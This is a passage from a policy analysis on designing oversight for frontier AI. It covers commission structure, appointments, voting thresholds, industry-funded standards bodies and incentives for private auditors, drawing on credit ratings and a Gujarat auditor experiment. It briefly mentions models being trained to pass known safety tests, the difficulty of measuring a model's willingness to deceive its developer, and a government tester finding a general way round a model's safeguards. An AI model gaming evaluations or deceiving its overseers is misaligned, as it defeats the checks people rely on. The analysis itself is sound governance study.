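| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Governor for five seats, with Senate confirmation; legislative leaders for four | Nine members | Seats reserved for particular backgrounds |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 members, two years, renewable | Expertise in AI; independence from AI providers; at least 80 per cent from EU and EFTA countries |
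| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | 40 members, three years | No more than two of one nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

### One head or several

A single head can act within hours, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. That speed matters when a model may already be attacking outside systems, as OpenAI's agent did in July. The June order against Anthropic's models shows the risk of letting one person decide, because no colleague of the commerce secretary had to agree to it and nobody inside the process could publish a dissent.

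A commission is slower, partly because Congress wanted it to be. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most federal commissions to announce their meetings in advance and hold them in public unless an exemption applies. If three members of a five-member commission settle a pending case in an informal conversation, they may be breaking the law.

Simple arithmetic supports having more than one judge of a model. Suppose that each member can correctly tell a safe model from a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time, and that the members make their mistakes independently. A single head then gets 20 per cent of models wrong. Five members who vote by simple majority get a model wrong only if at least three of them err, and the probability of that is

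10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent.

In practice, members' mistakes are correlated. If all five members read the same staff summary of the developer's own tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their five votes will be little more reliable than one. A commission therefore benefits from having several members vote only if they differ in training and can obtain their own evidence.

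A statute can combine the two forms by letting the chair alone order a hold of a few days, which lapses unless the other members vote to extend it.

### Who nominates and who confirms

The US Constitution limits who can appoint the members of a federal body. The president must nominate principal officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation, but it may not appoint officers itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court found the original Federal Election Commission unlawful because congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members.

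The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would therefore have to be an inferior officer, whose decisions a superior can review. The Court enforced that requirement in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a case about patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary. It held that the judges had too much power for inferior officers because nobody else in the executive branch could review their rulings, and it gave the head of the patent office authority to overrule them. An auditor that lost its licence could argue that nobody else in the executive branch could review the under secretary's decisions either. If the auditor won, a court would probably give the commerce secretary authority to overrule the under secretary.

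Senate confirmation gives people outside the administration a veto over appointments and makes candidates disclose their finances and answer questions in public. Its value as a check depends on who controls the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won a 56 to 44 majority in November, so from January a Republican president's nominees to an AI commission would need Democratic votes. Senators would not vote on an under secretary appointed under the July text.

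Confirmation is a weaker check when the president's party holds the Senate. The minority has been unable to filibuster these nominations since 2013, and since autumn 2025 senators have approved dozens of lower-ranking nominees at a time in a single vote. A hostile Senate, by contrast, can reject every nominee and leave the seats empty.

States have more freedom to divide appointments among several selectors. SB 1047 would have given five of nine seats to the governor, subject to confirmation by the state senate, and the other four to the leaders of the legislature. If the governor's appointees voted together, they could have decided every question that needed a simple majority. If the governor had instead filled four seats, one house three and the other two, no selector's appointees would have had a majority on their own.

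A statute can also have an outside group draw up a list of candidates. When the post of comptroller general falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders recommends names to the president, who is generally thought free to nominate somebody else. An AI statute could give that task to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Even a list that the president may ignore has some effect, because senators can ask why the nominee was not on it. A binding list of two or three names would invite a lawsuit on the ground that Congress had in effect made the appointment.

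### Qualifications and reserved seats

The bill that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July would require more of auditors than of the under secretary who licenses them. An auditor would have to give the technical qualifications of its staff and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. The clause on the under secretary requires neither, although federal ethics law would keep the under secretary out of cases that affected their own finances. The bill also provides for panels of experts to advise the under secretary on licences. These panels could make up for an under secretary's limited technical knowledge, but the under secretary would set the procedures for forming them.

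Congress can set members' qualifications by statute. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics blamed the poor federal response partly on an emergency agency whose head had little background in disasters. Congress then required future heads to have a demonstrated ability in emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that the requirement excluded many of the best-qualified people. A president could object to qualifications in an AI statute on the same grounds, and the courts have never settled how narrow such requirements may be.

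Qualifications for members are hard to word. Any confident nominee can satisfy "expertise in artificial intelligence". Requiring five years' work on training frontier models would exclude the unqualified, but it would also limit the choice to current and former employees of a few companies. There are suitable people outside those companies. Random Lengths News names four of the experts who advised on California's November recommendations, and three are professors who work on the governance of technology. Fewer outsiders have trained a frontier model. A commission of five could reasonably require one or two members with that experience and set broader qualifications for the others.

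SB 1047 went further and reserved seats by background. The governor would have chosen one member from the open-source community, which publishes AI models for anyone to use and modify, and one from the AI industry. Three more seats would have gone to experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Reserved seats guarantee that at least one member knows each subject, and members with different backgrounds are less likely to all make the same mistake.

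Reserving seats for particular groups also encourages members to act as delegates. The holder of an industry seat may feel bound to defend the industry, and other members may come to treat that person as speaking for the industry, whatever the person's own views. Someone must also decide who belongs to a group with no membership list, such as the open-source community. Under SB 1047, the governor would have decided, and could have filled the open-source seat with a critic of open models who had once published some code.

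Jayapal would reserve seats on the companies' own boards for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a board of eleven that decides by simple majority, these three members would need three more votes to approve or stop a release. The seats may still be worth having, because the members would see the board's papers and could object.

### Party limits

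Many federal commissions, like the FTC, allow one party to hold no more than a bare majority of seats. The rule guarantees that at least one member has reason to question the majority and knows enough to do it well. By custom, the other party's leaders suggest candidates for the remaining seats.

Even without dismissing anyone, a president can defeat the purpose of such a rule while complying with it, by ignoring the custom and nominating an independent or a sympathetic member of the other party. A future president might also challenge the limit in court as a restriction on the power to nominate.

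For AI, party may also be the wrong thing to balance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the Utah bill that died this year. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, and that the Republican White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In Congress, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is one of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. A president who wanted a permissive or a strict commission could find suitable members in both parties. A party limit would then have little effect on how members voted on models, though it might make their decisions harder to dismiss as partisan.

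### Nationality and the UN panel

International bodies balance their membership by nationality rather than by political party, as American bodies do. The General Assembly's resolution on the UN panel calls for members with outstanding expertise in AI and for geographical and gender balance, with attention to developing countries. It allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so the panel's 40 members must represent at least 20 nationalities.

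Under this limit, Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats, a tenth of the panel, although companies from their two countries train almost all frontier models. A selector who cared only about knowledge of those models would have chosen many more Americans and Chinese. The secretary-general's office had more than 2,600 candidates to choose from, but it could not have chosen a third American, however well qualified.

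Supporters of a wide geographic spread of members can reply that expertise in AI covers more than training models. A researcher in Nairobi or Manila may know better than one in San Francisco how a model performs in local languages or affects local elections. Governments may also be more willing to believe a report that people from their own region helped to write.

The spread of members did not persuade the United States, which has the most frontier developers. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Both American members are university researchers. The American delegation objected to the UN having such a role at all, so a different list would probably not have changed its vote.

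A panel that only reports can work despite gaps in its members' technical knowledge, because it can commission papers and question outside specialists. The gaps would matter more on a body with a veto, where some members would have to vote on test results they could not assess. One answer is to have one group assess the evidence and another vote on it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This gives governments a stake in the findings, but it also lets them soften the wording. An AI body with the same structure would have to prevent its voting members from editing the technical findings before they voted on them.

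The EU's rule is simpler than the UN's. At least 80 per cent of its panel must come from EU countries or from members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway, which leaves up to 12 of the 60 seats for everyone else. The Commission must also ensure fair geographical representation. With 60 seats for 27 member states, this limits expertise less than the UN's rule does, but most of the people who have built frontier models must still compete for the 12 seats open to other countries.

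### Term length and renewal

Short terms suit a field in which technical knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, but they also make members depend on whoever can reappoint them. Members of the EU panel serve for two years, and the European Commission decides whether to renew them. A member who pressed for an unwelcome alert about a European model would soon need the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry, to reappoint them if they wanted another term.

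The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows that this danger is real. Judges on its Appellate Body, which heard trade disputes between governments, served four years and could serve four more if every member government agreed. In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing decisions he had helped write. The remaining judges then knew that they could lose their jobs for ruling against the United States.

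A single long term avoids the problem. A governor of the Federal Reserve who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term. For AI, 14 years looks too long. A member appointed in 2012 for their knowledge of machine learning would have learned the subject before the methods behind today's models existed. A non-renewable term of six or seven years would be a reasonable compromise, especially if members had a budget for technical staff with more recent knowledge.

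Non-renewable terms also have a drawback: members must think about their next job, and the obvious employers are the companies they regulate. A ban on renewal therefore works best with limits on where members may work afterwards.

Statutes also differ on what happens when a term ends and no successor is ready. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must leave, while SEC commissioners can stay for up to about a year and a half. Staying on keeps the seat filled, but the president can end the arrangement at any time by getting a successor confirmed, so the member's job in effect depends on the president's approval.

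### How long a new president needs to fill a majority

Staggered terms delay a takeover by a calculable amount. If a body has *n* seats with evenly spaced terms of *T* years, one term ends every *T/n* years. A new president makes the *j*th appointment between (*j* − 1) × *T/n* and *j* × *T/n* years after taking office, depending on how soon the next term ends.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the SEC each have five seats and five-year terms, one of which ends each year. On that schedule, a new president appoints a third member, and so a majority, between two and three years into the first term. The Federal Reserve has seven seats, with one vacancy scheduled every two years. There, a new president appoints a fourth member, and so a majority, between six and eight years after the inauguration. A president who serves only one term fills two seats.

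If the president can remove members at will, neither delay applies. The president can dismiss as many members as necessary on the first day, and then has to wait only for the Senate to confirm replacements. Even that wait may be unnecessary. If two of five members already agree with the president, dismissing the other three leaves those two in control, provided that the quorum rules let them act.

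The formula gives the longest delay that a designer can hope for. It counts only the president's own appointments, but sympathetic members already in office can also supply votes. Under a party limit, a president who takes over from the other party usually inherits two sympathetic members out of five and needs only one vacancy among the other three seats. Members also resign early. Few governors of the Federal Reserve stay for 14 years, so presidents fill its seats faster than the statute suggests.

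Staggering also protects the choices of whoever is president when the body begins. Suppose Congress created the five-member commission in 2027, with first terms ending in the summers of 2028 to 2032. President Trump would nominate all five original members and fill the first seat to come open. A successor who took office in January 2029 would not make a third appointment until the summer of 2031. Congress could reduce this advantage by opening two seats only after the next inauguration.

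### The voting rule

If a body has *n* members and a model needs *k* votes for approval, any *k* members acting together can force an approval. Any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block one, because fewer than *k* others remain to vote for it. On a five-member commission with a simple majority, three members can do either. If approval needs four votes, four members can force it and two can block it.

The rule therefore also determines how quickly a new president's appointees can approve or block decisions. The table combines the rule with the formula for staggered terms, counting only the president's own appointees and assuming nobody leaves early.

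| Seats and vacancies | Votes needed to approve | Members who can force approval | Years until a new president has appointed them | Members who can force a block | Years until a new president has appointed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one a year | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Five, one a year | 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Five, one a year | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Seven, one every two years | 4 | 4 | 6–8 | 4 | 6–8 |
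| Seven, one every two years | 5 | 5 | 8–10 | 3 | 4–6 |

A higher threshold for approving releases makes it harder for someone who wants models released to take over the commission, and easier for someone who wants them stopped. If approval takes four votes out of five, a president hostile to one developer could have the two appointees needed to block its models before the end of the second year. How high the threshold should be depends on which kind of takeover the designer fears more.

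The right voting threshold also depends on which mistakes are worse. With the same five members as before, each right 80 per cent of the time, a simple majority approves about 6 per cent of dangerous models and blocks about 6 per cent of safe ones. If approval needs four votes, the commission approves 0.7 per cent of dangerous models but blocks 26 per cent of safe ones. The stricter rule may be a good choice if one wrong approval could kill thousands of people, but it is a poor choice if most models are harmless and the delay keeps useful medicines or security tools from the public.

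All this assumes that developers need the body's permission. If the body can only order a stop, a four-vote requirement lets two of its five members keep a dangerous model on the market. A drafter who copied the requirement from a licensing statute into a suspension statute as a precaution would make dangerous models harder to stop.

The Federal Election Commission has worked under a party-balance rule for decades. No more than three of its six members may belong to one party, and it needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty. When the parties disagree, the vote is often three to three and the case ends. Congress wanted to stop either party from using the commission against the other, and the rule does that, but it also leaves many alleged violations without a ruling. An AI commission with six members and the same rule could suspend a model only with votes from both parties.

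Jayapal's plan for the largest companies would create an even stronger blocking power. If Congress granted charters by ordinary legislation, most charter bills would need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so 41 senators could keep a company from operating. Charters would also need renewal every ten years, and 41 senators could block each renewal in the same way.

Finally, the statute must state whether approval requires a majority of all seats or only of the members present. If two of five seats are vacant and the three remaining members attend, two votes are a majority of those present. A majority of all seats is three, so the remaining members would have to be unanimous, and each vacancy would have the same effect as a vote against the model.

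## Limiting industry influence over standards bodies and auditors

An oversight body needs money, technical knowledge and access to models. If AI companies supply these, they can influence its work even when appointment rules keep their allies off it. Two arrangements that gained wide backing in 2026 carry this risk: a standards body that the industry funds, and private auditors that developers hire.

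### Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from the industry, to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that independent members would form the majority. His essay does not specify an independent majority or how members would be chosen.

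The body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a set of standard tests. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, possibly including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew.

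Several technology leaders welcomed the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, names the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation.

These companies could influence both the body's tests and its thresholds. Hassabis expected the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and to build its own secret tests later. Until then, developers would know roughly what the tests contained and could train their models to pass them. Industry members of the board would also help set the thresholds. They might want lenient thresholds for their own models, but they might equally want strict ones that a rival's cheaper open model could not meet.

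Companies would have the most influence during the voluntary stage, because a developer that disliked the tests could stop submitting models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but told reporters that the plan needed a precise path to mandatory review. Hassabis gave no date for the change and did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. If the board decides, its industry members could delay mandatory review by finding fault with the tests.

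### How FINRA's board can drift

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Ten seats go to people from the securities business, and member firms elect seven of these: small firms choose three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. The board itself appoints the public governors after a committee proposes names.

Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. But the by-laws count people as industry governors only while they work for a broker and for one year afterwards, so an executive who left a brokerage two years ago can take a public seat.

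The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift" on the board, in which public governors keep their formal majority but their own interests change until the board as a whole pays less attention to the public. Suppose a board has eleven public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive, which is roughly FINRA's make-up. One public governor joins the board of a company that sells software to brokers, and another starts advising an investment fund that owns shares in several. If both tend to side with the industry governors, the industry has 12 of the 22 votes, even though the board still follows the rules on the number of seats.

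Critics accuse FINRA of leniency. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly criticised it for favouring the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who considers its fines too low. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA put no firm on its new list of high-risk brokers in the first year after gaining the power to do so, though SLCG counted at least 13 that belonged there. SLCG makes its money advising on securities lawsuits, and even an accurate count would not show that the board's composition was the cause, since an understaffed or cautious regulator might also have listed no firms.

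Independent members could develop ties to industry faster on an AI board because the experts it needs are in such demand. A professor might join as an independent member, then accept free computing time from one developer or a consulting contract with another. The rule on independence should therefore cover shares, consulting fees, research grants, computing credits and the interests of close family. Members should have to declare these every year, and any member who acquires a disqualifying interest should give up the public seat.

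### Separating standards from testing

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose reducing the industry's influence by splitting the body's work. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and it would receive no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be a third function, structurally and financially separate from the other two.

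Using industry money for testing rather than for writing standards makes financial sense. Writing standards takes a modest staff, while testing needs large amounts of computing power, so industry would fund the more expensive work, which also involves fewer judgements. But testing tools are not neutral either. If the shared software measures hacking ability well and deception badly, every evaluator who uses it will miss the same dangers. Evaluators would therefore need the right to use other tools and money to build them.

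Secure funding with no connection to the industry is also hard to find. Congress can cut a government grant, and a rich donor may own shares in AI companies. A compulsory levy on developers is a reasonable compromise. The money still comes from the industry, but no company can reduce its payment because it dislikes a standard.

### How the FRONTIER Act would handle private auditors

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require two kinds of private check. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

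The second task involves far more judgement. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest assessors could disagree widely about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, so a lenient one would have considerable discretion to approve the safeguards.

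To get a licence, a would-be IVO would submit a plan to the new under secretary of commerce. The plan would set out the IVO's staff qualifications, its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, what it would do about faults, and which subcontractors it would use. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent. Regulations would define conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources.

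The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the under secretary first licensing one with the capacity to take on the work. If the under secretary never licensed any, the duty would never begin, so an administration that opposed the scheme could stop it by leaving applications unanswered.

Each developer would choose its own IVO from the licence-holders. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs has no equivalent rule on payment and no rule on rotation. The under secretary could add both by regulation.

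Once hired, the IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response. A redacted version would appear on the developer's website within 30 days of the report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

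The under secretary could read the unredacted report and order a second assessment to reproduce its findings. That is the bill's main protection against a false report, but the under secretary does not have to order the second assessment, and the bill does not require a different IVO to carry it out.

An IVO would lose its licence if the under secretary found that it had misled the government in its plan, departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence or kept using obsolete methods. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act, which gives IVOs a good reason to report faults in writing.

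The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to get firms to take the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a small one. But it leaves discipline almost entirely to the under secretary, though the Government Accountability Office would review the market every year.

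The November revision may have changed some of these provisions. *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced only a summary, with the full text to follow.

### What Illinois and California require

Illinois already has an audit law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, starting in 2028, an independent third party must audit each large frontier developer every year to check that it has complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

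The Illinois rules on independence closely resemble those for compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written shortly before the signing, lists a ban on any financial interest between auditor and developer apart from the fee, and on fees that depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier safety and must get the materials it reasonably needs.

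Those bans leave the main incentive in place. A developer can pay a flat fee for a harsh audit and legally hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient.

The state would also find it hard to catch a lenient auditor. Developers may redact the published report, and DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly lets any state body see the full version. Developers must keep that version while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators could perhaps obtain it through a court after an accident, too late to prevent the harm. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment giving the responsible agency the full report on request.

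California has approached the problem through two new laws on auditors. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. In September Governor Newsom issued an executive order that told a state agency to implement both sooner.

The order also asked for advice on a more intrusive measure. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that California was considering whether to require frontier developers to accept embedded independent verifiers, who would check that the company followed its safety framework and independently assess its safety tests. The order did not itself place verifiers in any company.

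Embedded verifiers could see things that a yearly audit misses, such as a model that staff use for months before release. They would also get to know the people they were checking, which could make them less impartial. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks and worry about this, so they move examiners between banks every few years. California would need a similar rule, and the verifiers would need an employer other than the developer.

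### The case for private measurement

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued just after *Trump v. Slaughter* that the ruling strengthened the case for private independent verification organizations (IVOs). His piece, *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, divides AI governance into the technical job of measuring what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and the political job of deciding how much danger to accept and what to do when a model exceeds it. Since no federal agency can now be independent of the president, he would leave the political decisions with elected officials and move as much measurement as possible to competing IVOs. CAISI would set measurement standards and receive the IVOs' reports. If the findings were public, a president could ignore them but could not easily hide them, and states or Congress could act on them.

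Freedman has a stake in this argument, because Fathom describes itself as having developed and championed the IVO model. He concedes that competition can go wrong and that accreditation can become a rubber stamp. His plan is weaker against political pressure. The government grants an IVO's licence and can revoke it, so a president who disliked the IVO's measurements could use the licence to put pressure on it.

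In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a remedy from accounting. He argues that AI companies already have safety procedures and publish a good deal about them, but lack a common written standard and outsiders to verify that each company has met it. He points out that California had begun to register inspectors without settling what standard they should apply.

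A committee run by the accounting profession began setting international accounting standards in 1973. The SEC would not recognise its rules until the committee reformed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments but no other power. By Gadinis's count, more than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

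An AI standards board could use the same funding arrangement as the American accounting board. Since 2002, the law has required listed companies to pay that board a fee. Before then, it depended partly on donations and sales of its publications. However, accountants had centuries of practice to draw on before anybody wrote international standards, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure deception in a model. An AI board would spend its early years choosing between immature tests, and developers would know more about those tests than anybody else.

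There is also a case for keeping measurement in government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Gadinis himself gives the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way round its safeguards and published the result. American testers have been less secure. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre had lost influence in disputes within the administration.

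### Firms that shop for a lenient auditor

Freedman expects the best verifiers to win the most work, but that depends on who chooses them. A developer about to launch a profitable model wants a quick and favourable report, so if developers choose, verifiers who provide such reports will tend to win, whether or not the reports are accurate.

Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example, and the Council on Foreign Relations article calls their business model the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies for their opinions, but afterwards the companies that issued the bonds paid. By the 2000s, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could ask several agencies what rating they were likely to give, then pay for the best one, so agencies with stricter methods lost business.

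Credit rating agencies earned their fees immediately, while any damage to their reputations from false ratings would come years later, and they knew this. A handful of banks arranged most of the deals, so offending one could lose an agency a lot of business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Falling house prices and poor models explain part of this figure, so it does not measure only the effect of banks shopping for favourable ratings.

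In 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment that would have had a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this type. The final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the system, so issuers still choose which agency rates their securities.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

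The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old system. At the 233 factories, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a few weeks and without telling the auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

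Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had picked numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, with the same skill and equipment but different incentives, and they reported more truthfully under the new one.

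Pollution from the factories also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because accurate reports changed the factories' behaviour by reaching a regulator that could close them.

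The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board receives the reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (IVOs) | The developer, from licence-holders | No rule in the section on IVOs; the developer hires | The under secretary may order another assessment |
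| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | No state body has an explicit right to the full report |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A central fund | Independent staff repeat a fifth of the measurements |

### What carries over to AI

The American schemes in the table resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. A simple calculation helps to show which of the new rules would work for frontier models. Suppose an auditor can gain *g* in future fees by softening a report. Somebody repeats the work with probability *p*, the repeat exposes a softened report with probability *d*, and exposure costs the auditor *L*. Softening the report pays if

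*g* > *p* × *d* × *L*.

Random assignment and central payment reduce *g*, because a grateful client cannot reward the auditor with more work. This should carry over well to AI, and may matter even more there. An AI auditor with two of five possible clients would lose half its income if one left, while an auditor in Gujarat that lost a factory could look for another among hundreds.

Assigning auditors by lottery does less to limit a developer's influence when few firms qualify. If there are only four, the developer can get to know all of them and hint to each about future jobs. The lottery also helps only if all four are competent, and the Council on Foreign Relations regards people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource of all.

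Because there are so few frontier models, a regulator can repeat the important tests on every one, which raises *p* from Gujarat's 0.2 to 1. But *d* is likely to be much lower. In Gujarat, a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. No comparable instrument measures a model's willingness to deceive its developer. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

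These two differences could roughly cancel out. If repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed nine in ten false readings, *p* × *d* was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A regulator who repeated every AI assessment but exposed only one in five softened reports would reach 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Both values of *d* are invented to illustrate how frequent repeats can partly make up for weak tests.

A regulator would also have too few reports to identify lenient auditors statistically. If five developers each had two reports a year, four auditors would share ten reports, or two or three each. That is far too few to tell a lenient auditor from one with careful clients. Because catastrophes are rare, an IVO might verify inadequate safeguards for years before anything exposed the mistake. The under secretary would therefore have to examine the auditors' work directly instead of waiting for results to show who was unreliable.

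### Who selects, who pays, and when people may change jobs

An official outside the developer should assign its auditor by public draw from qualified firms with no conflict of interest. The developer should be able to object only by proving a conflict. If it could reject one of three candidates without giving a reason, it would reject the strictest. When fewer than three firms qualify, a draw achieves little, so government testers should do the audits until more firms qualify.

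The auditor's fee should come from a compulsory levy on developers and be fixed before the work begins. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. A levy of 0.1 per cent of AI spending would raise at least $10 million over three years from each developer in the top tier. An auditor should accept no other benefit from any frontier developer, including consulting work, donations and shares, except the access to models and computing power it needs for its tests. The law should require developers to provide that access, because otherwise a developer could punish an auditor by slowing it down.

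Rotating auditors matters less once developers no longer choose them, but auditors can still grow friendly with a client or reluctant to admit they missed something last year. American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to step aside after five years. The EU generally requires companies to change the whole firm after ten, though countries can allow longer. Both periods are too long for AI, where five years covers several generations of models. Changing firms every three years would be better, with the old and new auditors overlapping for a few months. Each change exposes the developer's secrets to another firm, which is a reason not to rotate every year.

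Repeat checks must also stay secret until they begin. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the PCAOB, the board that inspects auditors. The employee brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. More leaks followed, and KPMG staff revised their audit papers before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Limits on officials' next jobs could make such leaks less likely. Federal law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can usually go to work immediately for a company they regulated. Members and senior staff of an AI oversight body should wait two years before working for any frontier developer or auditor. They should receive part of their salary while they wait, because few experts would otherwise accept the restriction.

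If an auditor's employee leaves to work for a developer they audited, the penalty should fall on the audit firm. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. An AI law could extend this rule to anyone who joins the developer's safety or research staff. This would work better than having auditors' employees promise in their contracts not to join developers, since California does not enforce most such agreements.

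Rules for people who come from the industry should set a fixed recusal period in advance. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Concern about a recent employer is legitimate, but without a general rule, an administration can apply it to one company's former staff and overlook another's. A two-year ban on handling a former employer's cases would treat everyone alike and still let the body hire people who have trained frontier models.

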